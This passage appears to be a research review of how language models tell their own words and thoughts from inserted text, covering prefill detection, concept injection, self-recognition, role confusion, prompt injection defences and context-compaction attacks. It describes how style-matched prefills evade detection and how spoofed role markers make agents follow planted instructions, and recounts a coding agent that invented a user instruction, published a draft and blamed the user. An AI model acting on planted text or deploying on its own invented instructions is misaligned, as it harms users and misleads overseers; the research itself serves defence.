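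The patch still worked even when it started only as the model began to analyse its finished answer. So the model seems to compare the answer with the plan when it has to report, rather than look up a verdict it reached while writing.

To test whether this comparison relied on the entropy effect, the researchers split the patch's influence into the part along the directions that represent entropy and surprise, and everything else. The entropy part alone didn't change the verdict, and the rest alone reproduced the whole effect. The researchers conclude that the explicit report uses a different mechanism.

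The evidence for this is a little weaker than it sounds, because the patch replaces one topic with another, and nobody would expect the directions for entropy to store a topic like "haggis". The model could still use those directions later, after comparing the topic with the answer.

Another experiment makes a clean separation less likely. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) showed the same Llama model short summaries and asked whether it or someone else had written them. On average, it gave the answer "Me" a probability of 0.85 for its own summaries and 0.16 for human ones. For both kinds, steering the early layers strongly towards low entropy raised the probability to about 0.99, and steering them strongly the other way lowered it to about 0.05.

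Steering along the entropy direction can therefore change whether the model explicitly claims authorship, although at these strengths it only made the model claim every summary or none. Most of the effect came from steering the tokens before the summary. When G. steered only the summary's tokens, the model denied writing its own summaries regardless of the steering direction. Judging who wrote a summary is a different task from detecting a prefill, so the two may rely on entropy to different degrees.

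### Disowning a word

Lindsey's experiment in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* gives similar evidence for Claude models. He showed a model a sentence and asked what word came to mind, but prefilled the reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When he then asked whether the model had meant to say it, the model typically said it was an accident.

When Lindsey injected a vector for "bread" into the activations before the prefilled word, the model was more likely to accept the word as intended. It sometimes made up a reason why bread had come to mind, much as the split-brain patient explained the shovel. He tested 50 pairs of sentences and words. Injecting the vector later, during the question of whether the word was an accident, didn't have a similar effect.

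Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the effect most strongly. In Opus 4.1, the effect was greatest just past halfway through the layers, while noticing an injected thought worked best about two-thirds of the way through. Lindsey takes this as a sign that the two abilities have different mechanisms.

He describes the injected vector as a planted intention, but it might instead act as false evidence about the conversation. If the activations on the sentence suggest bread, then "bread" looks like a sensible reply, and a model that worked out its answer afresh would make the same mistake. On either reading, the model seems to check whether a word fits what it computed earlier, so words it never wrote could also pass if they fit.

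### How often models notice a prefill

Many safety tests insert text into a model's turn, and their results may be misleading if the model notices. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, measured how often eight models notice. They asked each model to choose between harmless options, such as indie and blockbuster games, and kept only the questions on which it gave the same preference in all seven wordings. They then inserted a piece of reasoning, the opening of an answer, or a complete earlier reply, which usually argued for the other option. Afterwards they asked the model whether any of its previous words had been inserted, and it had to answer immediately.

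Claude Opus 4.5 flagged 34% of the inserted reasoning, 35% of the openings and 9% of the earlier replies. It never flagged text it had written. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 89% of the reasoning and 66% of the openings, with false alarms on at most 4% of its own text. The highest false-alarm rate was 7.9%, for Gemini 3 Flash on reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3 flagged almost nothing.

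These rates depend on how the question is asked. In a comparison of wordings, letting Opus 4.5 think before answering raised its accuracy on inserted reasoning from 72% to 96% (guessing would give 50%). Leaving out any mention of prefill attacks lowered its accuracy. Models almost never objected when the researchers only asked them to continue a conversation with a replaced turn.

A model's return to its original preference is a poor sign that it noticed the inserted text. Across models and conditions, the correlation between detection accuracy and the rate of returning was only 0.08. With inserted openings, Opus 4.5 flagged the text but followed it anyway in 28% of cases. With inserted earlier replies, it returned to its own preference without flagging anything, also in 28% of cases.

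On questions about ethics and power-seeking, Opus 4.5 reverted after inserted reasoning in 87% of cases, up from 49% on the harmless questions, but its detection accuracy fell to 53%. It tended to attribute the inserted view to its own mistake or to the question.

### What gives a prefill away

Wang and colleagues separated style from preference by having other models rephrase the inserted text without changing its argument. Rephrasing multiplied the odds that the three Claude models would flag the text by 4.7 to 22.7. An increase of 4.7 times in the odds would raise a detection rate of 10% to about 34%. Style had no effect on Gemini 3 Flash, but its odds of flagging the text were 3.7 times higher when the text argued against its preference.

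Preference mattered much more for reverting. In all eight models, text that argued for the other option multiplied the odds of reverting by 6.5 to 32. Rephrasing had little consistent effect on those odds.

Models detected far fewer insertions when the text closely imitated their own style. The researchers gave each model five of its own untouched answers as examples and had it write the insertions in that style. Opus 4.5 then flagged 6% of the reasoning and none of the openings or earlier replies. At the other extreme, the researchers rewrote the insertions in pirate dialect, capitals or baby talk. Gemma 3 27B, which flagged almost nothing in the main test, flagged 96% of the baby talk but only 1% of the text in capitals. Some models that seem unable to notice prefills may therefore notice them when the style differs more.

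When Opus 4.5 explained why it had flagged inserted reasoning, it cited an unusual structure in 97% of cases, mainly the visible tag around the reasoning. The researchers had used that tag because they couldn't insert text into the model's real hidden reasoning. For inserted openings, it mostly cited a voice that didn't sound like its own. The reasons it gave may not be what led it to flag the text.

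In longer transcripts of coding work, some models judged authorship partly by whether the work succeeded. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly claimed a successful bug fix that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written, adding, "I remember the whole thinking process." GPT-5.2 also claimed successful work more readily than failed work. Claude Opus 4.6 denied writing nearly everything, including most of its own successful work.

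Hidden formatting also misled models. The testing software had added a tag, invisible in its normal viewer, to messages that GPT-5.2 had written. Opus 4.5 sometimes cited the tag as evidence that it hadn't written the messages. Keeping the tag instead of removing it shifted the model's attribution rate by 24 percentage points on chat logs, and by 8.5 points in the opposite direction on coding tasks.

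The persona a model adopts can also change its answer. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) gave open models a system prompt describing a gullible, insecure assistant, with no mention of authorship or tampering. With this prompt, Llama-3.1-8B denied tampering in about 98% of cases, whether or not there was a prefill. Without the prompt, it denied tampering in 83% of prefilled cases.

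Models can sometimes locate foreign text as well as detect its presence. In *Detecting Foreign Content in Self-Generated Text*, Zhu, Bassman and colleagues had one model write a story and another edit part of it, then asked the first to find the edited part. Six models did better than chance on 36,000 stories. Their accuracy varied a lot depending on which models wrote and edited the story, and it fell as the stories got longer.

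### Familiar wording or a "self" direction?

Most studies of self-recognition present text to a model in a new conversation. The cache then holds no trace of the original writing, so the model has to judge from the text alone whether it wrote it. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a set of tests for such abilities, calls this task "amnesic authorship attribution".

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, gave models pairs of news summaries and asked which summary in each pair they had written. GPT-4 was right 73.5% of the time. After training on 500 examples, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 exceeded 90%. The better a model recognised its own summaries, the more it preferred them when judging quality.

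When shown one summary at a time, GPT-4 rarely identified any as its own, even those it had written, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 tended to identify all of them as their own. According to Lindsey's review of earlier work, Davidson and colleagues found no consistent self-recognition, and the models they tested picked the answer they judged best.

A model could recognise its own text by how predictable the wording is to it. The usual measure is perplexity, which is e raised to the average surprise per token, so an average surprise of 2 nats gives a perplexity of about 7.4. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model.

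Perplexity seems to explain much of a model's preference for its own text. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) found that models acting as judges favour text with low perplexity whether or not they wrote it. But perplexity may not explain all of the preference, because in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), judges still favoured their own output among the texts with the lowest perplexity. On a scale where 1 means no favouritism, they scored 1.48 on programming tasks but only 1.03 on health questions.

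Perplexity is worse at explaining models' answers about authorship. In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2024) first found that Llama3-8b-Instruct was using length as a clue. After they cut all texts to the same length, the model could still distinguish its own text from human text, but mostly not from other assistants' text. Given one text at a time, it did better than chance on three of four datasets, with 57% to 66% correct. The base version was at chance on all four.

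The model's judgements barely correlated with perplexity (at most 0.16), even though the model would have done better in most comparisons by relying on perplexity alone. In one dataset, its own text had lower perplexity than the human text in 99% of pairs.

Ackerman and Panickssery also found a direction in the model's activations that affects whether it claims a text as its own. To find it, they subtracted the average activations on human texts from those on the model's own texts, using 290 pairs that the model had judged correctly. Adding this vector around layer 16 of 32 made the model say it had written any text, and subtracting it made the model deny writing any text. Removing the direction from the activations cut claims of authorship from about 50% to under 30%, so the model normally uses it. Adding the vector only to the tokens of the text being judged also worked.

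However, the texts that activated the direction most were cheerful and conversational, while unpleasant or highly technical texts pointed the other way. These are roughly the kinds of text that assistant training encourages and discourages. In early layers, the direction also responded to these kinds of text in the base model, which can't recognise its own writing. The assistant version seems to have learned to infer "I wrote this" from "this sounds like an assistant", so the direction isn't evidence that it remembers writing the text.

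Perplexity and the "self" direction are compatible explanations. Perplexity may be one clue to whether the model wrote a text, while the direction appears to represent the model's resulting classification, which could rest on several clues.

G.'s summaries suggest that predictability is one of them. He had Llama write as 22 characters and then asked it, in its default role, which summaries it had written. It claimed 89% of a librarian's but only 5% of a pirate's. Its claims fell as the following gap grew:

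gap = (entropy when the default assistant reads the text) − (entropy when the character reads it)

The correlation across the characters was −0.81. But the model also classified famous texts such as the Declaration of Independence as not its own, even though its entropy on them was very low, so low entropy alone isn't enough for it to classify a text as its own.

Activations contain much better evidence of whether a model wrote a text than models seem to use in their answers. In *LLM Self-Recognition*, Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026) trained a linear probe to distinguish a model's short news summaries from those by BBC journalists. For four models, the probe's AUROC was at least 0.98 even without the original article. Perplexity had an AUROC between 0.32 and 0.52 without the article, but at least 0.97 with it. The probe may have detected the BBC's house style, or machine-written text in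 general, since all the other summaries were by BBC journalists.

### A record or a guess

A record of authorship would have to depend on whether the model produced the words, regardless of how they sound. Researchers can test for one by having a model write something unlike its usual text, with the software set to choose improbable tokens more often. The model would still claim this text if it had a record, but would disown it if it were guessing from style. When G. tried this with summaries, the model's confidence that it had written them collapsed. Guessing would produce that result, but the model could only guess, because it saw the summaries in a new conversation.

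Within a single conversation, the cache gives a model more evidence about which text it wrote, but not a complete record, because the same text in the same place produces the same activations, whoever wrote it. At most, the model can notice that the words differ from what it had planned.

Even so, comparing text with a stored plan gives a model better evidence of authorship than style does, because the comparison draws on what happened in that conversation. The cache-patching experiment comes closest to showing that models make this comparison, since the verdict changed while the visible text stayed the same. A stricter test would offer the model two continuations in its own style that are equally likely given the visible prompt, only one of which matches the plan in its cache. If the model reliably claimed the matching one as its own, it couldn't be relying on style or on how well the text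 fits the prompt.

A full record of what a model generated has to come from outside its ordinary processing. Operators can log the model's output or mark the text itself. Ardoin and colleagues took two copies of Llama-3.1-8B and added a different random vector to each copy's activations while it wrote. A classifier that read the activations on the finished texts could then tell which copy had written each one, with an F1 score of 0.99. The mark records which copy wrote the text, but reading it requires a separately trained classifier.

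## Remembering who said what in a conversation

Within a conversation, a model has better evidence of authorship than style or a stored plan, because role tags record who sent each message. Models can still get the sender wrong. In *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code*, Dwyer describes asking Anthropic's coding agent for the five worst typos in a draft article. The agent listed them, then wrote "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy", and published the draft. When Dwyer asked about this, the agent replied that he had sent the message.

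In a follow-up, *Claude mixes up who said what*, Dwyer (2026) collects similar cases from other users and suspects that the software around the model caused them. If that software had stored the model's text as a user message, the model correctly read a wrong tag. But people have reported the same kind of mistake with other models and interfaces, often in conversations near the maximum length, so some models may confuse speakers without any software error. These anecdotes can't settle the cause, but experiments in which researchers control the tags can at least show what models do when the tags are right.

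### Word pairs, with and without a delay

*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* adapts the word-pair task from research on human memory. The researchers tested six open models: four versions of Google's Gemma 3, with 12 or 27 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama 3.3 and Llama 4. In each trial, the model received a first word and either a second word to copy or a blank to fill with a word of its own. It rated how closely the two words were related, labeled the second word "external" (given) or "internal" (its own), and rated its confidence in that label.

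In the first experiment, this question came soon afterwards, in the same turn or a few turns later. All six models attributed all their own words correctly, which isn't difficult when the prompt with the blank is still in the context. Accuracy on the given words varied. With the steps in separate turns, it was 100% for Llama 3.3 but only 47.9% for the standard 12-billion-parameter Gemma.

Some of these errors began as copying mistakes. When this Gemma model had to do everything in one reply, it wrote a different word from the one it was given in 63.2% of trials. It's hard to call the model wrong for labeling a word "internal" when it had just substituted that word itself. But copying mistakes don't explain the result in separate turns, where the model copied 129 of 144 words correctly and then attributed only 53.5% of those 129 to the right source.

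The second experiment added a delay in the form of more text between the pairs and the questions about sources. Each model worked through 10 or 20 pairs, half of them with a blank, before answering the questions. It did this 200 times in each condition. In half of the conditions, it was told after each answer whether it was right. Without this feedback, the models attributed 76% of the given words correctly but only 38% of their own.

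### Bias and sensitivity

The models scored below 50%, the rate expected from guessing, on their own words. A preference for answering "external" could explain this, since a model that always gave that answer would get all the given words right and all its own words wrong without being able to tell the two apart. Researchers therefore separate sensitivity, which is how well the answers distinguish the two sources, from bias, which is a preference for one answer.

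Count it as a hit when a model calls its own word "internal" (38%) and as a false alarm when it calls a given word "internal" (24%). With z and c defined as in the grating experiments, the sensitivity d′ and the criterion c are

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate) = −0.31 − (−0.71) = 0.40

c = −½ × (−0.31 − 0.71) = 0.51

A d′ of 0 would mean the answers don't distinguish the sources, and a positive c means the models avoid answering "internal". They answered "external" for 76% of the given words and 62% of their own, so they identified only 38% of their own words correctly. With the same sensitivity and no bias, they would have got about 58% of each kind right. The gap between 76% and 38% therefore comes from bias, and the models weren't good at recognising either kind.

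With feedback, accuracy was about 57% for both kinds of word. The same calculation gives a d′ of 0.33 and a c of almost 0. On these pooled figures, feedback removed the bias without making the models any better at telling the sources apart.

The models differed widely, which the pooled figures don't show. When the researchers calculated d′ separately for each conversation without feedback, it was close to 0 for most models but averaged 2.01 for Llama 3.3 after 10 pairs and 1.62 after 20. A conversation with 10 pairs has only five words of each kind, so the standard correction for perfect scores limits d′ to about 2.8, and Llama 3.3 wasn't far from that maximum. One of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma models called all its own words "external" in 376 of 400 conversations and all of them "internal" in the other 24.

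With feedback, the standard 12-billion-parameter Gemma's d′ fell to −0.95 after 10 pairs, which without bias would mean getting about 32% right. Guessing would get 50%, so the model's answers did contain information about the source, but with the two labels swapped. The test's design may explain a small part of this reversal. Each test has equal numbers of both kinds of word, so a model that always repeated whichever source had just been correct would be right only 44% of the time.

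Llama 3.3 became slightly more accurate with feedback after 10 pairs (d′ rose to 2.28), but it now tended to be more confident when it was wrong than when it was right (AUROC of 0.34 for confidence as a predictor of accuracy). This came from differences in confidence between given and generated words. Among given words alone, its confidence became a better guide to accuracy.

The word lists came from a study of people, who also tended to report imagined words as seen. But people in such studies do well above chance, while most of these models barely did better than guessing. The bias probably has a different cause too. People tend to make this error when a related word comes to mind so easily that it leaves little trace of mental work, but the models' accuracy hardly depended on how related the words were. In the first experiment, the models made only the opposite error, calling given words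 "internal".

### Was the information still there?

Unlike people relying on memory, the models had a transcript of the conversation. Each pair appeared in an earlier user turn, either with its second word or with a blank, so a model only had to check there to tell whether it had been given the word or had generated it. Finding the word in the assistant's turn wasn't enough, because the models had also copied the given words into their replies.

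The failure therefore seems to be in using available information, provided the whole conversation was still in the context. The researchers left the context length at the software's default and don't report whether the longer conversations fitted. If the software dropped the earliest turns, some errors were due to lost information. Llama 3.3's good results with the same number of pairs make dropped turns less likely as a general explanation, although the defaults could differ between models.

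All six models date from 2024 or 2025 and are much weaker than the best current ones. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* runs a related test, "Who Said What", on newer models. The researchers put a conversation in the context, picked a short phrase that occurred only once, and asked the model whether the message containing it was a tool result, meaning output from a program or web page the model had called up. Some conversations were misleading because part of a message read as if it came from someone else. Others consisted of random web text, made misleading by ordinary text that looked like role markers.

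Gemini 3.6 Flash made mistakes when the formatting was misleading, but rarely when the content was. GPT-5.4 made more mistakes with misleading content than with misleading formatting, and Qwen3.5-27B failed completely on both. The researchers designed these conversations to mislead, so the results don't show how often models make such mistakes in ordinary use. On the researchers' own tool-use tasks without misleading text, every model they tested chose the right action more than 95% of the time.

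### Tags, formatting and style

A model could always identify the role of a piece of text correctly. Genuine role markers contain special tokens that the software never produces from the text of a message, so the model only has to find the latest such token and read the role next to it. Two transformer layers are enough for this. But in ordinary training data, style and formatting nearly always match the marked role, so a model that relies on them makes few errors, and training does little to teach it to use the markers instead.

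The researchers showed this with a small two-layer model. At first, it judged roles by content. After training on examples with misleading content, it relied on formatting instead, but still didn't distinguish genuine markers from imitations. Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-27B against misleading content likewise helped very little against misleading formatting, and training against misleading formatting didn't help with content at all. *The Illusion of Role Separation* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) found that fine-tuned models also identified roles by the type of task and by how close the text was to the beginning of the input. The models relied on these two shortcuts less when the numbers encoding each token's position were changed to mark the boundary between roles.

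Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, looked at how models represent roles internally. They placed identical passages of web text under five different tags (system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool) and trained a linear probe to identify the tag from the activations. The text was the same each time, so the probe could only learn the effect of the tags. They then applied it to a conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI that writes out its reasoning before it answers:

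| Tags around the model's reasoning | Average probability the probe gave to "reasoning" |
|---|---|
| Correct tags | 85% |
| No tags | 83% |
| User tags | 85% |

Text that sounds like reasoning thus has much the same effect on these activations as the reasoning tag, even when it appears under the wrong tag. Ye and colleagues conclude that the boundary between roles doesn't exist in the model's internal representations. This goes further than the evidence, because different inputs produce different activations. The tag must therefore leave some trace, which a single linear probe could miss.

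The probe's measurements are related to behaviour. In 1,000 trials, agents that read text planted by an outsider acted on it in 2% of cases where the probe measured the least role confusion and in 70% where it measured the most. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) found that tags also affect behaviour, since moving identical text from one role tag to another changed how often models pointed out an error in it. These findings are compatible if models use the tag when the text fits several roles and tend to follow the style when tag and style conflict.

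Role probes can also serve as a defence. The software knows the true role of every message, so it can raise an alarm when the probe indicates that the model is treating part of a tool result as the user's words. The role-spoofing study trained probes on conversations made of random tokens, which have no style to learn from. These probes almost perfectly separated normal tool results from ones that imitated a user, and did better than probes trained on examples of these imitations.

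Asking the model who had sent each part worked as well, unless the text being tested contained instructions about how to answer that question. With such instructions added, Gemma 4 31B attributed almost none of the imitations to the user, and Qwen3.5-27B attributed only 25%. The probes still detected the imitations, so the activations showed how a model had classified the text even when its answer didn't.

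Other studies have found signals that indicate which character a model is playing. Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, had Qwen 3.5 9B reflect on 720 conversations, once from the user's point of view and once from the assistant's. They subtracted the average activations for the assistant's view from those for the user's. Adding the resulting vector at layer 11 while the model wrote a request raised the score for how much its style resembled a real user's from 1.51 to 3.76 out of 5. Subtracting the vector lowered the score to 1.05.

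In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. The assistant's core features stayed active when a model played an assigned persona, but not when it wrote a character in a story. Neither study tested whether models can identify the author of an earlier message. A signal that the assistant is speaking could be just as strong when someone else has written the assistant's lines.

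### Marking every token

Role tags only mark where a message begins and ends, so the model has to work out the role of every word in between. Some researchers have changed the architecture so that each token carries its own label. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, distinguish instructions from data, such as the text of an email that the model has to summarise. They leave the vectors of instruction tokens unchanged and rotate those of data tokens by 90 degrees before the first layer. The rotation takes the numbers in pairs:

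(x₁, x₂) → (−x₂, x₁)

For example, (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3). The new vector has the same length as the old one and is at a right angle to it, since 3 × (−1) + 1 × 3 = 0. Every word thus has two versions, so instructions and data are distinguishable from the first layer. The rotation is fixed and adds no parameters, but the model needs fine-tuning to use it. Zverev and colleagues used about 52,000 ordinary examples of instructions and answers, with no training against attacks.

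The test for this effect places an unrelated instruction either among the instructions or in the data. A model scores well if it follows the instruction in the first position and ignores it in the second. The rotation raised the score by 12.3 percentage points for Llama 2 7B and by 44.1 for Mistral 7B, with other models in between. The comparison was with ordinary models that had the same fine-tuning and used special tokens to mark the two parts. On two sets of tests with instructions planted in text, the average success rate of the planted instructions fell from 14.7% to 4.9% in one set and from 45% to 36% in the other.

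An earlier method, ISE, adds a learned vector to the data tokens instead of rotating them, and it didn't consistently improve the score. Zverev and colleagues found that ISE separated instructions from data less well in the deeper layers. Their tests covered only single exchanges, and the rotation method doesn't label the model's own words.

Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, do include one. Their software labels each token as coming from the operator, the model itself, the user or other trusted material, or an untrusted source. The model adds a learned vector for the label to the token's own vector. It also adds a number B, which depends on the two labels, to the match between a query and a key:

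match = (query · key)/√d + B(label of query, label of key)

Here d is the number of entries in each query and key. At the start of the second stage of training, B is strongly negative when the model's or the user's tokens attend to untrusted tokens, and zero otherwise. For instance, a value of −3 would divide an untrusted token's weight relative to the others by about 20.

Planted instructions succeeded in 17% to 33% of cases with an undefended Llama 3 8B, and Zhang and colleagues report rates near zero for their version. However, at least one of their four tests was too easy. In the training data and the matching held-out test, they inserted each planted instruction into a trusted text and labelled only the instruction as untrusted, so the label marked exactly the words to ignore. Ordinary software would have to label a whole web page as untrusted, and a model that can hardly attend to the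 page can't summarise it.

The label for the model's own words comes closest to the "generated here" flag that ordinary transformers lack. But Zhang and colleagues tested the model's resistance to attacks and its general usefulness, not whether it could identify who wrote what. Their method also does little to help the model distinguish its own words from the user's. B starts at zero between those two labels, and the extra training objectives separate only the operator's label from the user's. Repeating the word-pair test with and without such labels would show whether they help.

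### When the software changes the record

The software that assigns labels to tokens can mislabel them. When a conversation approaches the maximum length, many agent programs compact it by having a model summarize the earlier turns and continuing from the summary. In *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. In every one, the software inserted the summary as a user message. A model that then attributes its own summary to the user is reading the label correctly. This could explain some mix-ups in long conversations, though the published anecdotes don't establish that it does.

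Remembering who said what matters most for security systems that work out what an agent may do from the user's latest message. In one test, the user had stated which account to pay, and a notice that the agent read gave a different one. After the conversation was compacted into a summary, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. When the system worked from the summary, it allowed payment to the account in the notice in 91% of cases with one model setting the permissions and 59% with another. It never allowed that payment when it worked from the user's own words.

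Better summaries can't fully solve this, because there is a limit to what anyone can infer from text alone. Fei and colleagues proved that

P(accept | genuine) − P(accept | forged) ≤ TV

The total variation distance (TV) is the largest gap that any test of the text could achieve between how often it accepts genuine records and how often it accepts forged ones. If that gap is 20 percentage points, a system that accepts 95% of genuine records must accept at least 75% of forged ones. If a forger copies the format and typical contents of genuine records perfectly, the gap is zero. Consistent with this, the summarising models often marked planted instructions as suspicious, since genuine records don't contain commands to the model, but rarely marked a false account number.

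Fei and colleagues propose a defence that keeps a separate record of the user's words. The software attaches a cryptographic code to each user message when it arrives and copies the message unchanged through every compaction. The agent still reads the summary, but the permission system reads only the user's messages. It first checks that nobody has altered, reordered or removed any, and if a check fails, it permits nothing. In 40 attacked tasks, none of the actions the attacker wanted went through. But if the user leaves a detail to a document, such as the account number on an invoice, that detail is only as reliable as the system's evidence of where the document came from.

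## Telling injected activations from input text

Researchers can check a conversation log to see who wrote a message, even when the model gets it wrong. They have no such log of what a model represents internally as it reads, such as bread during a sentence about clocks. In concept injection, they add the content themselves, so they know it is in the activations and not in the text. The closest equivalent in people would be to stimulate the fusiform gyrus and ask whether something was on the screen.

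A probe can usually find the trace that an injected vector leaves in a model's activations. Finding it shows little, because the researchers already knew the vector was there. The open questions are whether the model uses the trace and whether it can report it.

### Asking about an injected thought

In the main experiment of *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey told Claude models that he could inject "thoughts" into their activations and would do so on half the trials. He then asked, "Do you detect an injected thought? If so, what is the injected thought about?"

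He made vectors for 50 words using the subtraction method described earlier, then added one of them at a single layer from just before the question until the end of the model's answer.

To succeed, a model had to say that it detected a thought and then name the word or something close to it. The order matters because a vector for "bread", for example, also makes the model more likely to write about bread, and a model that had already written the word could infer the injection from its own output.

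Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the model. The production models never reported an injection in 100 trials without one, so their true false-alarm rate is probably below 3%. The base models often reported injected thoughts when there were none, and none of these models identified injected words more often than it raised false alarms.

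Lindsey tested two simpler explanations for why models report detecting injected concepts. The first was that the vectors might make a model say "yes" to anything. He injected them during 20 questions whose correct answer is no, such as whether penguins live at the North Pole, and the models didn't say "yes" more often. The second was that a model might claim to detect a thought so that it can talk about the injected concept, such as bread. He told Opus 4.1 that it could talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing, and it still detected injections in 18% of 50 trials.

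The size of the disturbance doesn't explain the result either. Random vectors had to be about four times as strong before the model detected any, and even then it detected only 9 in 100.

The answers depended on the explanation given before the question. When Lindsey left it out and asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injection raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of the 50 answers suggested that the model had noticed the injected concept.

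### Thoughts against text

The injected vectors come from activations on text about a word, so a model might mistake an injected "bread" for a word it had read. Lindsey tested this by injecting the vector only on the tokens of an unrelated sentence, such as "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly." In separate runs, he asked the model either to repeat the sentence or to say what word it thought about while reading it. Both requests ended with "Answer immediately."

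A model passed if it copied the sentence exactly and its word matched the injected one. To check the word, another Claude model picked the closest match to the answer from a list of ten words, so a random answer would match about 10% of the time. Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, all the models did well above chance, and Opus 4 and 4.1 did best.

Lindsey warns that the result probably depends on details of the prompt and the injection. Leaving out "Answer immediately" made the Opus models much worse at the task. He treats the experiment as proof that the ability exists, but not that it is general. He also doesn't find the result very surprising, since a model's middle and later layers are known to hold content more abstract than the words of the input. Repeating the line may use attention heads in early layers, which read the words, while answering the question about a thought may use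 heads in later layers.

A model could pass this test without knowing the source of either item. The vector makes "bread" a likely answer to any question about associations, and the model can copy the sentence as long as the injection hasn't damaged the information about its words. The two requests were also made in separate runs, so the model never had to sort the two items in one answer. The result does show that the two kinds of content stay separate and that the model uses the right one for each request, but not that it can report that "bread" wasn't in the sentence. Asking whether the word appeared there would test that directly. In a version with images, *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) found that a model can list an injected concept among the things it sees.

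### Injected or just unusual?

In the first experiment, the model could choose only between an injection and nothing. "Someone altered my activations" and "something here is unusual" were true on the same trials, so a general detector of unusual states would have produced the same answers as one specific to injections. Lindsey suggests such a general mechanism, which would respond when activations differ from what would be expected in that context. He notes that it couldn't compare activations with one fixed baseline, because what is normal depends on the prompt.

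Singh and colleagues separated the two possibilities by adding a third kind of trial. In these trials, they left the activations unchanged and inserted text such as "You are obsessed with apples. Everything you want to say somehow relates to apples." just before the explanation of the experiment. In one version of the test, the model could answer only "injection" or "no injection". In the other, it could also answer that someone had manipulated the prompt.

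| Model | Two options | Three options |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-70B | Detects injections with few false alarms, but also calls the obsession text an injection | Near chance, with a preference for "injection" |
| Qwen3-32B | Same pattern | Mostly answers that nothing happened |
| Gemma 3-27B | Largely reproduces Lindsey's result | Doesn't separate the two |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Almost never reports an injection | Doesn't separate the two |

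The mistakes with two options are partly excusable. A model that has just read that it is obsessed with apples has no accurate answer to choose, and "injection" may seem closer than "nothing". But the models still failed with three options, when one answer was correct and the evidence for it was in the context. This failure is consistent with a general sensitivity to anything irregular. It also resembles the word-pair experiments, in which most models failed to use a transcript they could have checked.

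Singh and colleagues distinguish source monitoring from their main concern, whether models form representations of their own representations. A system could represent its own states without knowing where they came from, or learn to recognise the typical traces of an injection without representing its states. But the three-option test provides direct evidence about whether a model can tell internal content from text, and these models did not pass it.

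The result may not hold for other models or other injections. An earlier version of the paper lists layer 2 as the best place to inject in Llama 3.1-70B, which has 80 layers. A vector added there goes through almost the whole network, as an ordinary word's vector does, so it may be harder to tell from text than one added two-thirds of the way through. The researchers couldn't test the Claude models from the original experiment because outsiders can't access their activations. They conclude that success with two options isn't evidence of introspection, but they don't conclude that these models lack it. They expect that training could teach a model to tell injected activations from input text.

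The earlier version also raised the possibility that the task can't be solved in general, because for most injections, some text would probably produce a similar state. That would be true if the model had access only to the state, but it also has the text and can in principle check whether anything there accounts for the state.

### Noticing something without knowing what

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the first experiment with two large open models and 821 concepts. The rates below count only coherent answers and refusals to introspect, and the first two rows give the layer with the highest rate:

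| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1-405B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported an injection | 53.9% | 31.7% |
| Named the right concept | 13.9% | 12.9% |
| False alarms without an injection | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |
| "Apple" as a share of wrong guesses | 74.8% | 21.3% |

When the models guessed wrong, they tended to name common, concrete and pleasant things, whatever the researchers had injected. If they had partial access to the content, their wrong guesses should have been related to it, such as "flour" for "bread". "Apple" may be close to a default noun for Qwen, which gave it a probability of 97% when asked to name a word. Lindsey had also seen hints of this when he injected the negatives of concept vectors. Claude detected them about as well as ordinary ones but named words with no discernible pattern.

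Three further experiments suggest that detecting an injection and naming it are separate processes. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped injecting at the end of the prompt, Qwen detected about as many injections as before but mentioned the right concept much less often at middle and late layers. They also replaced Qwen's earlier "Ok." with the concept word, for instance "Bread.", which raised correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points and detection by up to 11.4. Qwen's wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into its answer, and its right ones after 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer.

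Models therefore seem to name the concept correctly largely because the vector is still influencing their output. The model first reports that something is unusual, then guesses what it is, and the vector sometimes pushes the guess toward the right answer. Lederman and Mahowald compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account of how people explain their own behaviour. This process also means that the success rate in the original experiment, which requires both a report and a correct name, understates how often models detect something and overstates how well they can identify it.

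A model's "yes" is not always reliable evidence that it detected an injection, because injected models also say yes to false claims. At many layers, an injected model was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say so about itself. At one of the better settings, Qwen said in 29% of cases that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At such settings, it reported its own injection more often than it made either of these claims, so a general tendency to say yes explains part of the effect there but not all of it.

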